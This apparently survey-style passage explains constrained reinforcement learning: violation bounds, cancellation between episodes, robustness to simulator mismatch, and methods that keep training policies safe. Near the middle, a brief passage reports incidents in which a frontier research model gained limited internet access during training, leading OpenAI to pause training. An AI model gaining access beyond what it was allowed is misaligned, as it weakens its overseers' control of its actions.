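| Step 0.01 | 0 | 4,000 | 2 |
| Step 0.001 | 64 | 4,032 | 18 |
| Step 0.001, regularized with $\tau = 0.1$ | 69 | 69 | 10.006 |

The regularized learner has the highest signed sum and by far the lowest positive-part sum. But its final cost is slightly over the limit, because it solves a slightly different problem. Regularization shrinks $\lambda$ by $\tau\lambda$ per unit of step size, so $\lambda$ stays constant only if the cost exceeds the limit by $\tau\lambda$, or about 0.006. If $\tau$ never changes, the positive-part sum grows by about 6 every thousand episodes. A smaller $\tau$ reduces this excess but also weakens the damping, so the step size must shrink even faster. At a step size of 0.01, the learner with $\tau = 0.1$ still swings between near-extremes.

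This trade-off is one reason the exponent in Müller and colleagues' theorem is so high. For $K$ episodes, they choose $\tau = K^{-1/7}$, a step size proportional to $K^{-5/7}$, and a maximum Lagrange multiplier proportional to $K^{1/14}$. The bound on the leak is $\tau$ times the maximum multiplier, so it shrinks only as $K^{-1/14}$ and adds up to $K^{13/14}$ (about $K^{0.93}$) over $K$ episodes. The maximum has to grow because, with several constraints, their bound on each violation includes a term that shrinks only as the maximum rises.

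The theorem covers an agent that is still learning its environment and uses optimistic estimates of rewards, costs and entropy. It assumes Slater's condition but not a known safe policy. The proof also shows that the last policy converges. If the agent knows the true model, it needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-10}$ updates to reach a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the constraint limit and of the best reward.

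Müller and colleagues also compared the standard and regularized methods in a simulation with five states, five actions, five steps per episode and one constraint. They generated the problem at random but made safety conflict with reward, because otherwise the agent could easily satisfy the constraint and nothing would oscillate. They tried six parameter settings for each algorithm and reported the best one's results, averaged over five runs.

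The standard method did better on the signed sums, and its signed loss of reward could be negative because its policies earned more on average than any safe policy could. But it kept violating the limit throughout the run, while the regularized method's oscillations died down. A larger learning rate made the standard method oscillate faster without changing the size of the swings, as the pendulum picture suggests. The regularized method's parameters had to be chosen by experiment, because with the values from the theorem its advantage would have taken many more episodes to appear. The experiment shows that cancellation can happen in real runs of a standard algorithm, but it used one small problem built to produce a conflict, so it can't show how often this happens in practice.

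### Down to the square root

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reduced the growth from $K^{0.93}$ to $\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, that is a drop from about 380,000 to 1,000. In each episode, their algorithm, CPD-PO, sets the Lagrange multiplier to zero if the policy's estimated cost is within the limit and to a fixed high value otherwise, so the multiplier does not build up.

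In the two-policy example, any violation penalty above 1/16 makes the even mixture the only optimal policy. Playing the reckless policy less often loses reward, and playing it more often adds more penalty than reward. Because the penalty doesn't depend on past violations, a gradual learner turns back as soon as it crosses the limit, and smaller steps now produce smaller swings.

The switching multiplier also lets the proof bound the positive-part sum. The multiplier times the excess is zero in safe episodes, so they cannot offset violations in other episodes. If an episode has $L$ steps and the safest policy is $\rho$ below the limit, the multiplier's high value is $(L+1)/\rho$. A value of $L/\rho$ would be enough to cancel any reward gained by violating the limit. The extra $1/\rho$ makes each unit of excess a net loss, so a policy learner whose total loss is small must also have a small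 positive-part sum.

CPD-PO needs the value of $\rho$ to set the penalty for violations. Its bound on lost reward gets worse as $\rho$ shrinks, but its bound on violation does not, because the learner's error and the loss per unit of excess both grow with $1/\rho$. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) finds the same pattern in problems with a single decision per round.

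In *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, Stradi and colleagues present WC-OPS, an algorithm that doesn't use a Lagrange multiplier. Like OptCMDP, it works out which policies could be within the limit given the data so far, and it then takes a small step toward higher reward inside that set. It needs no strictly safe policy, so it also works with a limit of zero, and its positive-part sum still grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithms. In their synthetic tests, it had much lower violation than both OptCMDP and a standard primal-dual method. However, it has to solve an optimization problem over all the states and actions in every episode, which primal-dual methods were meant to avoid.

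That positive-part bound also assumes that costs come from a fixed distribution. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) allows costs to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next and proves a $\sqrt{K}$ bound without Slater's condition. Computation does not depend on the number of states, because rewards, costs and transitions are linear in a list of known features. But the agent must see the full cost function after each episode, including the costs of actions it did not take. It is also compared only with policies that would have met the limit in every episode.

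None of these square-root bounds guarantees that the last policy is safe. To get such a guarantee, Zuo and colleagues return to regularization and add a safety margin that shrinks over time. In the two-policy example, the regularized learner settles 0.006 over the limit, and tightening the limit by slightly more than that would make its final policy feasible. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, tightens the limit to cover every source of error at once, with a margin that shrinks no faster than the errors. Earlier safety-margin methods ensured only that the margins outweighed the errors in total, which is enough for the signed sum but not for the positive-part sum.

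FlexDOME's positive-part sum is nearly constant, but its bound on lost reward grows as $K^{5/6}$, and the constant in the violation bound can be very large. The proof allows any amount of violation until the margin is small enough, and for episodes of five steps the length of this period includes a factor of about two million, before other constants. In the experiments, which had 20 states and five runs, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 0.00001 because the theoretical one was too conservative. The near-zero violations they observed are encouraging but do not test the theorem's margin. When they removed the regularization, the severe oscillations returned.

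Guarantees for the last policy now also require fewer episodes. Tran and colleagues reduced the number needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ from $\varepsilon^{-14}$, which they derive from the earlier analysis of regularized methods, to $\varepsilon^{-6}$. Ignoring constants, that is a million episodes instead of a hundred trillion at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. FlexDOME's stated figure of $\varepsilon^{-4}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is lower, but it may not fully include the time needed to learn the environment. With the shrinking steps used for its training total, the estimation error falls as $K^{-1/6}$, which again means $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes. When the agent knows the true model, the method of Lu and colleagues needs about $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ policy updates.

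### When an average is enough

Cancellation did not harm the advertiser's budget, and *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) describes the signed sum as the standard measure for budgets and long-run averages. Cancellation can also be harmless for energy use. Suppose a delivery robot is allowed an average of 10 kilowatt-hours a day. If its daily use alternates between 18 and 2, it uses 300 in a 30-day month, exactly its allowance, and the electricity bill is the same as if it had used 10 every day.

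Even here, the robot needs a source for the extra energy in the meantime. The learner with a step size of 0.001 uses 144 kilowatt-hours in its first eight days instead of 80, and it never makes up most of the difference by using less later. That is fine if the robot draws from the grid and the owner can afford it, but a robot with a 10 kilowatt-hour battery would stop on the first day.

Later caution could not undo the harm in the anesthesia example, and Müller and colleagues make the same point about crashing a vehicle into a wall. But irreversible harm does not by itself make the signed sum the wrong measure. If cost is the number of injuries, alternating between 18 and 2 injures as many people as a steady 10. The cautious episodes prevent injuries that the limit would have allowed, so someone who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer the steady policy.

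The average misleads when harm rises faster than the constraint cost. Zuo and colleagues mention power grids, where exceeding a threshold puts mechanical or thermal stress on equipment. A line that carries 10 units safely may burn out at 18, and carrying 2 the next day will not repair it. Averages can also be unfair when different people bear the risk in different episodes. If a hospital promises every patient a risk of at most 10%, it breaks that promise to a patient who faces 18%, even if the next patient faces 2%.

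The positive-part sum detects the broken promise but can miss the burned-out line. Like the coin-flipping robot, a hospital or grid operator that tosses a fair coin between 18 and 2 has a positive-part sum of zero. Every patient then has a 10% risk before the coin lands, but the line still burns out the first time it carries 18. Protecting the line therefore requires a limit on the load itself. A limit on expected cost is enough for the hospital, as long as it holds for every patient.

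## When the training environment is not the real one

Learner A broke the limit during training but ended with a safe policy. An agent can also respect the limit throughout training and then break it in use, usually because it trained in a different environment. That environment may be a simulator or an earlier version of the world, as when a car learns on dry roads in June and drives on wet ones in November. The true model $M^*$ then describes the environment where the agent is used, and the agent has never acted there.

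A positive-part sum of zero guaranteed a feasible last policy only because both were defined under the same model. If the agent trains in a simulator $M_{\text{sim}}$, a sum of zero means that $J_c(\pi_k, M_{\text{sim}}) \le d$ for every policy it ran, but this doesn't guarantee that $J_c(\pi_K, M^*) \le d$. Training longer in the simulator doesn't help, because the extra episodes don't reveal how the simulator differs from the real environment. If the agent instead learns a model from real data, the model's errors tend to shrink as more data arrive.

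### A car that stops in time

A car travelling at 10 m/s brakes for an obstacle 9 m ahead. Its stopping distance at full braking is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ is the friction between tires and road, and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². The simulator sets the friction at 0.7, so the car stops in 7.3 m. On the real road the friction is 0.5 and the car needs 10.2 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 3.4 m/s.

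Suppose that the limit is 0.1 crashes per episode. Ten thousand simulated stops produce no crashes and a positive-part sum of zero. On the real road, the same policy crashes in every episode, which is ten times the limit. The risk rises abruptly as the simulator becomes less accurate. The car stops 6 cm short of the obstacle with a friction of 0.57 but crashes every time with a friction of 0.56.

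The best policy under a limit usually sits right at the limit, so training tends to leave no safety margin. An agent rewarded for speed will approach at 11.1 m/s rather than 10 m/s, because in the simulator it can still stop just in time. At 11.1 m/s, a real friction coefficient of 0.69 is enough to cause a crash. Even a small simulator error in the harmful direction can therefore make the policy infeasible.

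Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues measured this effect at DeepMind in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020). They trained policies on ten simulated control tasks until each policy satisfied its constraint in expectation, then ran the same policies with altered physics. The larger the alteration, the further the policies exceeded the constraint limit and the more their reward fell. The researchers had in mind changes with ordinary causes, such as wear and badly calibrated sensors.

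### The worst plausible environment

Robust constrained learning replaces the single training environment with a set of plausible ones, called the uncertainty set and written $\mathcal{P}$. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes it as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the available data. *Fuz-RL* (2026) defines it by distance, as every model within a chosen radius of a *nominal* model, which would be the simulator at its standard settings. The agent then solves

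$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M \in \mathcal{P}} J_r(\pi, M) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{M \in \mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi, M) \le d.$$

If the true model is in the set, the policy's expected cost under it is at most the worst-case cost, so the policy is feasible in the real environment. OptCMDP also considered a set of plausible models, but it required the limit to hold in at least one of them rather than in all of them, as required here.

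If the set contains every friction value from 0.5 to 0.9, the worst case for the car is 0.5, and it must approach the obstacle at no more than 9.4 m/s to guarantee that it never crashes. This guarantee doesn't cover friction values outside the set. On ice with a friction of 0.1, a car at 9.4 m/s needs 45 m to stop.

The environment that is worst for reward may not be the one that is worst for cost. A headwind delays the car's arrival but helps it brake, while a tailwind does the opposite. The worst environment can also change whenever the policy changes, so an update that fixes the policy's behavior in one bad environment may not fix it in another. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, warn that strong duality, which primal-dual methods need, may fail when the model is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain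 Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) develops a method that does not rely on strong duality.

### The first deep-learning methods

Mankowitz and colleagues modified existing algorithms to account for worst cases. Their agent acted only in the standard simulator, but at every step the simulator also computed where the same action would have led in three altered versions. The agent updated its estimate of future cost using the worst of these outcomes. The penalty weight on cost depended on this worst-case estimate, so it could stay above zero even when the agent was well within the limit in the standard simulator.

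Choosing the worst outcome separately at every step is more pessimistic than assuming any one bad environment. For example, a pole that the agent has to balance could be long at one step and short at the next. This assumption, called *rectangularity*, makes the worst case much easier to compute.

Mankowitz and colleagues tested the trained agents on nine or ten alterations per task that had not appeared in training. They used two underlying algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, and averaged the results over six tasks.

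| Version | Excess over the limit (D4PG) | Excess over the limit (DMPO) | Return (D4PG) | Return (DMPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained learning | 0.18 | 0.19 | 673 | 599 |
| Worst case for reward only | 0.17 | 0.19 | 708 | 686 |
| Worst case for cost only | 0.11 | 0.12 | 684 | 674 |
| Worst case for both | 0.10 | 0.10 | 734 | 752 |

Planning for the worst reward barely improved safety, while planning for the worst cost removed roughly 40% of the excess. The remaining 0.10 is still large, because the limits themselves were only 0.1 or 0.115 in the tasks that Mankowitz and colleagues describe in detail. Training against three altered environments does not ensure that a policy will stay within the limits in a fourth.

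Sun and colleagues objected that this approach evaluates a policy in the worst case but then improves it with an ordinary update, which may not improve the worst case at all. Their algorithm, robust constrained policy optimization (RCPO), repeats two steps:

1. Estimate the environment in $\mathcal{P}$ that is worst for the current policy's reward, and find a better policy for that environment close to the current one.
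2. Estimate the environment that is worst for the constraint, and move to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint there, according to a local approximation.

Staying close to the current policy matters because the worst environments are then unlikely to change much during the update. Sun and colleagues prove a bound on how far each new policy can violate the worst-case constraint. The bound shrinks as the update gets smaller, but it is very loose. Their constraint requires a discounted total to stay above a threshold, and that total cannot exceed 200 with the discount factor of 0.995 from their neural network experiment. With their step size of 0.001, the bound allows a shortfall of more than 500,000, even before including a factor that grows with the number of actions.

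The experiments were more encouraging. In a gambling problem and a small frozen-lake grid, RCPO satisfied the constraint throughout training, while a constrained method that ignored model mismatch and a robust method without a constraint both violated it. In a third problem, all the methods satisfied the constraint, so the results did not distinguish them. Sun and colleagues also added random noise to a simulated task in which a robot gathers objects. RCPO satisfied the constraint in that task and earned much more reward than two non-robust methods.

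### Tests on real robots

All these tests took place in simulators, with one simulated environment standing in for reality. But *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies in simulation and ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, without further learning on the real machines.

They compared their method with *domain randomization*, the standard technique for moving policies from simulators to robots. It trains the agent in many simulated environments with randomly drawn physical properties and, for a constrained problem, limits the average cost over all of them. A policy can meet that limit and still be dangerous in some environments. Suppose the car trains with frictions drawn evenly from 0.5 to 0.9 and may crash in 10% of episodes. It can then approach the obstacle at 9.76 m/s, which causes a crash whenever the friction is below 0.54. A tenth of the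 simulated roads have friction that low, so the policy is within the limit, but the car would crash every time on a real road with the same friction.

As and colleagues bound the real cost by the average simulated cost plus a term for the simulators' errors:

$$J_c(\pi, M^*) \le \overline{J_c}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\overline{D}(\pi).$$

Here $\overline{J_c}$ is the average simulated cost, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\overline{D}$ is the average distance between the simulators' predicted next states and the real ones, over the situations the policy encounters, and $L$ is the rate at which future cost can change with the state. The bound resembles the cost simulation lemma behind CAP, but it measures errors by distance instead of total variation, which suits physical machines better. If a simulator predicts a speed of 9.31 m/s and the true speed is 9.32 m/s, the prediction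 is completely wrong under total variation because the two values are not equal.

Nobody can calculate $\overline{D}$ without data from the real machine, so As and colleagues use disagreement among the simulators instead. At every step they try the same action in several simulators, measure the variance of the resulting states, and add a multiple of it to the cost. For example, after a tenth of a second of full braking, cars on roads with friction coefficients of 0.5 and 0.7 differ in speed by about 0.2 m/s. If they brake gently at 4 m/s², their speeds don't differ, because both roads provide enough grip. The penalty therefore encourages the agent to slow to about 8.5 m/s, from which gentle braking is enough.

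The resulting policy is provably feasible in the real environment if the penalty is at least as large as the true error term. The size of the penalty depends on the multiplier, which engineers have to choose without knowing the error. The method works best when the real environment is close to the simulated ones. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, they may all make the same wrong prediction.

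On both machines, domain randomization met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it. This evidence is direct but limited, since each policy had only five trials on the car and ten on the four-legged robot. SPiDR also met the limit in all six of the simulation-only tests that As and colleagues ran with different environments for training and testing. In one of them, a car race, the training simulator lacked some of the physics of the test environment, and SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the limit.

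*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) addresses robustness to outside actors whose behavior can depend on the agent's policy, as other drivers might respond to a cautious car. It trains the agent against an opponent that tries to lower the agent's reward and make it violate the constraint. *RobustRLlib* (2026) provides a benchmark for measuring safety and robustness together by keeping the cost limit in place when the environment shifts.

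### The price in reward

A policy that meets the limit in every environment in the set also meets it in the nominal one. The robust agent therefore chooses from a smaller collection of policies, and its best reward in the nominal environment can only stay the same or fall. For a car that can see 9 m ahead and must always be able to stop within that distance, the loss depends on the most slippery road in the set:

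| Lowest friction in the set | Highest safe speed | Time to drive 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11.1 m/s | 90 s |
| 0.5 | 9.4 m/s | 106 s |
| 0.3 | 7.3 m/s | 137 s |
| 0.1 | 4.2 m/s | 238 s |

If the real friction is 0.5, allowing for it adds 16 seconds. Allowing for ice as well more than doubles the time and makes the car no safer on this road. The choice of set therefore matters, and Mankowitz and colleagues note that people usually make it by hand, using their knowledge of the task. On a simulated walking task, their robust agents kept costs far below the limit, which they took as a sign that the agents were too cautious. A softer version that averaged rewards over the set, instead of assuming the worst, did nearly as well overall but tended to fail when the alterations were large.

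*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) says that robust methods usually give up nominal performance for conservative guarantees. But in a changed environment, the robust agents in the DeepMind experiments earned more reward than the ordinary ones, whose policies no longer suited the physics. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which limits the highest cost at any step, compares methods on the simulated robot HalfCheetah. Every method was safe during training, and the robust one earned less reward. In a perturbed test environment, the robust method stayed within its limit and earned the most. However, the test perturbation was milder than the one used in its training, so the experiment did not show how the method handles changes it was not trained for.

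On real machines, As and colleagues found that caution caused little loss of performance. Their four-legged robot performed about as well as one trained with ordinary domain randomization. Their race car performed better, because the less cautious policy drove too fast and overshot its target.

Memory could further reduce the loss in performance. A car with memory can tap its brakes early in a drive, estimate the friction, and speed up if the road is dry, whereas a car without memory has to treat every road as the most slippery one. As and colleagues acknowledge that policies with memory are the more complete choice for randomized environments, but used policies without it for simplicity.

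### When a training violation is harm

A crash in a simulator damages nothing and shows the agent what to avoid. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) therefore trains a guide policy in a controlled environment, where it need not be safe, and then uses it to make learning safer in the real world. When an agent trains entirely in simulation, anyone it could hurt needs to know how much the final policy violates the constraints in the real environment. The violations during simulated training matter mainly to researchers who want to know how the same algorithm would behave if it had to learn in the real environment.

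When training takes place on a physical robot, with real users, or in software that can reach live systems, constraint violations can harm people or cause damage that needs repair. Violations during training therefore matter as well as constraint satisfaction under the true model. Testing carries the same risk. When As and colleagues evaluated domain randomization on real hardware, the constraint violations they recorded happened on that hardware, even though training was over.

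By 2019, most successes of reinforcement learning had relied on simulators, but Ray and colleagues predicted that training would move into the real world. Their examples of what could go wrong included damage to power grids and false answers to questions about medical emergencies.

That shift has been uneven. Robot training still relies heavily on simulation. Simulators are now fast enough that As and colleagues could run between 5 and 200 million steps, depending on the algorithm, in under an hour on a single graphics card. At least one developer of large AI models, OpenAI, did train them on live systems, but it has since pulled back. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported in October that the company would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training, after a series of incidents.

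In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described pausing training after a research model gained limited internet access. This was an incident during training, not a measurement of expected cost in a CMDP, and no test of the final model would record it.

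## Keeping every training policy within the limit

The goal for an agent that must learn on a live system can be either to have a safe policy at the end of training or to run only safe policies throughout. The first goal is easier, though even that has drawbacks.

### A safe policy at the end

A guarantee for the returned policy has two versions, both of which require the policy's expected reward to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any feasible policy can achieve. *Relaxed feasibility* allows the policy's cost to exceed the limit by up to $\varepsilon$, so that $J_c(\hat\pi, M^*) \le d + \varepsilon$. *Strict feasibility* requires $J_c(\hat\pi, M^*) \le d$.

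Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) proved in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* that strict feasibility requires more samples than relaxed feasibility, whatever the algorithm. They gave the learner a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Relaxed feasibility requires about as many samples as learning without any constraint. The number required for strict feasibility grows as $\zeta$ shrinks, where $\zeta$ is the margin by which the safest policy stays below the limit.

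Liu, Li and Yang extend these results to agents that must collect their data by acting, in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ episodes (relaxed)}, \qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2} \ \text{ episodes (strict)}.$$

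Strict feasibility therefore takes $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as many. With ten steps per episode, that is 25 times as many if $\zeta$ is 2 and 400 times if $\zeta$ is 0.5.

The extra factor comes from a safety margin. To return a strictly feasible policy, the algorithm plans with a limit of $d - \Delta$, where $\Delta = \zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$. The tighter limit lowers the achievable reward only slightly. An agent could follow the best feasible policy and switch to the safest one in a share $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes, lowering its expected cost to $d - \Delta$ or less. An episode's reward is at most $H$, so the switch loses at most $H\Delta/\zeta = \varepsilon/2$ on average, leaving the other half of $\varepsilon$ for learning errors. However, errors in estimated cost must now stay within $\Delta$, which is much smaller than $\varepsilon$. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\Delta$ in the relaxed formula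 gives $4SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, which matches the strict figure except for the factor of 4.

Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm returns a mixture of all its training policies, which can be feasible even if many of them were not. Like OptCMDP, it underestimates costs in order to explore, and early in training it does so by far more than $\Delta$. The bound on violation during training applies to the signed sum and, again omitting constants and planning errors, has the form $\sqrt{SAH^3K} - \Delta K$. It rises until a quarter of the way through the run and returns to zero at the end. For a problem with 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, and $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ both equal to 0.5, the margin $\Delta$ is 0.0125, the run lasts about 512 million episodes, and the bound peaks at 1.6 million. No individual training policy, including the last, is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint.

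### Trying the unknown a quarter of the time

Keeping every policy within the limit requires prior knowledge, as the example with two unknown actions showed. Suppose the agent knows that one action has a cost of 0 and that another has an expected cost of at most 1, and the limit is 0.25. If the agent takes the second action with probability 0.25 in each episode, and the first otherwise, its expected cost is at most 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The agent can therefore explore from the first episode without running an infeasible policy.

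As data come in, the agent can take the action more often. Suppose the action's true cost is 0.35, the observed average equals it, and the 95% intervals are the same as in the table for the optimistic agent. This agent plans with the highest plausible cost, whereas the optimistic agent used the lowest.

| Trials of the unknown action | Highest plausible cost | Probability of taking it | True expected cost of the policy |
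|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 185 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 740 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 18,500 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.24 |

The best feasible policy takes the higher-reward action 71% of the time. The optimistic agent approached that figure from above and broke the limit on the way. This one approaches it from below, which gives up some reward. After 740 trials, it still takes the action in only 63% of episodes because it cannot yet rule out a cost of 0.40.

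### From one action to a whole policy

OptPess-LP, an algorithm that Liu, Zhou and colleagues present in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, applies this idea to problems with many states. It needs a known policy $\pi_0$ whose expected cost $c_0$ is strictly below the limit. Before each episode it goes through five steps:

1. It estimates the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from all earlier episodes.
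2. It adds $(1 + HS)\sqrt{Z/n}$ to every estimated cost, where $n$ is the number of visits to that combination of step, state and action, and $Z$ is a logarithmic factor. The 1 covers the error in the cost itself. The $HS$ covers errors about where the action leads, since the agent may misjudge the probability of each of $S$ next states, and the rest of the episode can cost up to $H$.
3. It computes the expected cost of $\pi_0$ in the learned model with these inflated costs. Unless the result is below the midpoint between $c_0$ and the limit, the agent runs $\pi_0$ for another episode.
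4. Once $\pi_0$ passes, the algorithm admits every policy whose inflated cost is within the limit.
5. From the admitted policies it picks the one with the highest reward, using reward estimates that it has also inflated, and the agent runs it.

The inflated costs serve the same purpose as CAP's penalty for uncertainty. At first they are so high that even $\pi_0$ fails the check, although $\pi_0$ is known to be safe. Each episode with $\pi_0$ adds data about the states it visits, which reduces the inflation there. Once $\pi_0$ passes by some margin, policies close to it pass too. Running those policies provides data about states slightly further away.

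Liu, Zhou and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that OptPess-LP runs is feasible under the true model. The positive-part sum is then exactly zero. They also bound the total reward lost compared with the best feasible policy. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that does not grow with $K$, the bound is

$$\frac{H^3}{d - c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK}.$$

This is $H/(d-c_0)$ times their version of the bound for OptCMDP, so halving the known policy's margin doubles the bound. The best policy often fails the pessimistic check, so the proof uses a mixture of the best policy and $\pi_0$ instead. If $\pi_0$ is barely below the limit, the mixture can include only a little of the best policy. The algorithm makes up for this with larger reward bonuses, which keep the agent trying unfamiliar actions for longer.

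A small margin also prolongs the initial period in which the agent uses only the policy it already knows. For margins below 1, the worst-case bound on that period is $H^4S^3A/(d-c_0)^2$ episodes, again without constants and logarithms. In the problem with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the bound is 320 million episodes for a margin of 1 and 1.3 billion for a margin of 0.5.

### Without a known safe policy

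The same paper has a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, which requires knowing only the expected cost $c_0$ of some policy, not the policy itself. This primal-dual method tightens the cost limit by a safety margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the episode number. The margin makes the penalty weight on cost rise faster. At first the margin may be so large that no policy can meet the tightened limit, but the rising weight still pushes the agent toward lower costs. The algorithm does not solve linear programs, so each episode takes much less computation.

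Liu, Zhou and colleagues prove that the total training violation stays below a constant, however many episodes the agent runs. They add up the signed violations and take the positive part only at the end, so errors can cancel, as in other primal-dual methods. The shrinking margin keeps later policies slightly below the limit on average, offsetting the early excess. They acknowledge that the algorithm violates the constraint in initial episodes.

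Violations may not stop there, however. In each episode the algorithm picks a single best action for every state rather than randomizing. The earlier agent has a reckless policy 8 over the limit and a cautious one 8 below it. To meet its reward guarantee, the algorithm must earn nearly as much as an even mixture of the two, so it has to play the reckless policy in about half of its episodes. The signed sum stays bounded, but the positive-part sum grows by an average of about 4 per episode throughout training. Stradi and colleagues proved that the positive-part sum can be bounded without a known safe policy, but this requires a different kind of algorithm.

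*Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2023) also doesn't require a known safe policy. Before each episode, the agent draws one plausible model at random and plans with it, tightening the limit by a margin that shrinks over time. It needs to know only a cost below the limit that some policy can achieve in every environment it considers possible. The bound on violation is again a constant, and the bound on lost reward grows more slowly with the number of states. But the violation bound applies to a signed sum over episodes, averaged over possible environments. Costs below the limit in environments the agent never faced can therefore offset costs above it in the one it did face.

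### Small steps for large networks

These algorithms keep separate counts for every state, so none of them can handle a robot whose state consists of dozens of continuous variables. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO for neural network policies. CPO tries to move from one feasible policy to the next in steps small enough that it can predict the new policy's cost using data from the old one.

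The prediction relies on the *cost advantage* $A_c(s,a)$. This is the extra cost that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then returns to the old policy, compared with following the old policy all along. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the predicted cost of a new policy $\pi$ is

$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\ a \sim \pi}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr].$$

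This average is approximate because it uses the new policy's actions but the states that the old policy visits. A robot that turns a little more sharply will drift into parts of the room that the old policy rarely reached, and the formula does not account for what happens there. CPO therefore considers only a *trust region*, the set of policies whose action probabilities differ little, on average, from those of the old one. Among these, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that keeps predicted cost within the limit. It recomputes the weight on cost at every update, so the weight cannot accumulate across updates and overshoot.

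Achiam and colleagues bound how far the new policy can exceed the limit:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_c.$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the trust region, and $\epsilon_c$ is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state, ignoring its sign. With the paper's settings of $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is about $5{,}600\,\epsilon_c$. If each step costs at most 1, no policy's discounted cost can exceed 200, so the bound is useful only if $\epsilon_c$ is below about 0.036. The limits in the running tasks were 5 and 10. The paper also derives an update that would keep every policy feasible, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

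Even this bound applies to an idealized algorithm with exact averages. The actual program estimates them from samples and replaces the constraint with a linear approximation. Sometimes a bad step leaves the agent so far over the limit that no policy it can reach in one step appears to satisfy the constraint. CPO then takes a step that only reduces cost. To make such steps rarer, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin in most of their tasks, raising the cost by the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps.

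"Constrained Policy Optimization" tests its algorithm, CPO, on a simulated point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. One task rewarded running in a wide circle but required the agent to stay inside a narrower strip. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit throughout training, while a primal-dual method with the same trust region often exceeded the limit or became too cautious. With the four-legged robot, the primal-dual method roughly met the limit until about update 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost jumped. The curves are averages over five or ten runs, so they could hide individual runs that exceeded the limit. On a later benchmark, Ray and colleagues found that CPO often missed its limit.

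### Handing over to a cautious policy

In 2026, two research groups, largely at ETH Zurich, returned to the stronger guarantee for robots with continuous states. SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data. At every step of exploration, SOOPER checks whether it could still hand control to that policy without exceeding the limit.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the robot has incurred a cost of 12 so far in the episode. Its exploring policy proposes an action. The learned model predicts a further cost of 8 if the robot takes this action and then drives cautiously to the end, and SOOPER adds 3 for the model's uncertainty. The total is 23, so the robot goes ahead. A few steps later the figures are 14, 8 and 4, which add up to 26, and the cautious policy takes over. The robot thus always holds back enough of its budget for a cautious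 finish. (The actual method also discounts later costs.)

Between episodes, the agent practices in its learned model, where a simulated episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have collected from that point, so it learns to avoid the handover if it can collect more without one. Ending the episode there removes the constraint from the practice problem, so ordinary reinforcement learning can solve it. A bonus for visiting uncertain states leads the agent to collect data that will let it explore further before the next handover.

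The safety proof requires a cautious policy whose future cost from every state is no higher than that of the best feasible policy, because the cautious policy may have to take over in any state. A policy that is safe from its usual starting state may still fail when it takes over elsewhere, just as a driver who never has an accident when starting from a parking space may be unable to avoid one if he takes the wheel at full speed beside a wall.

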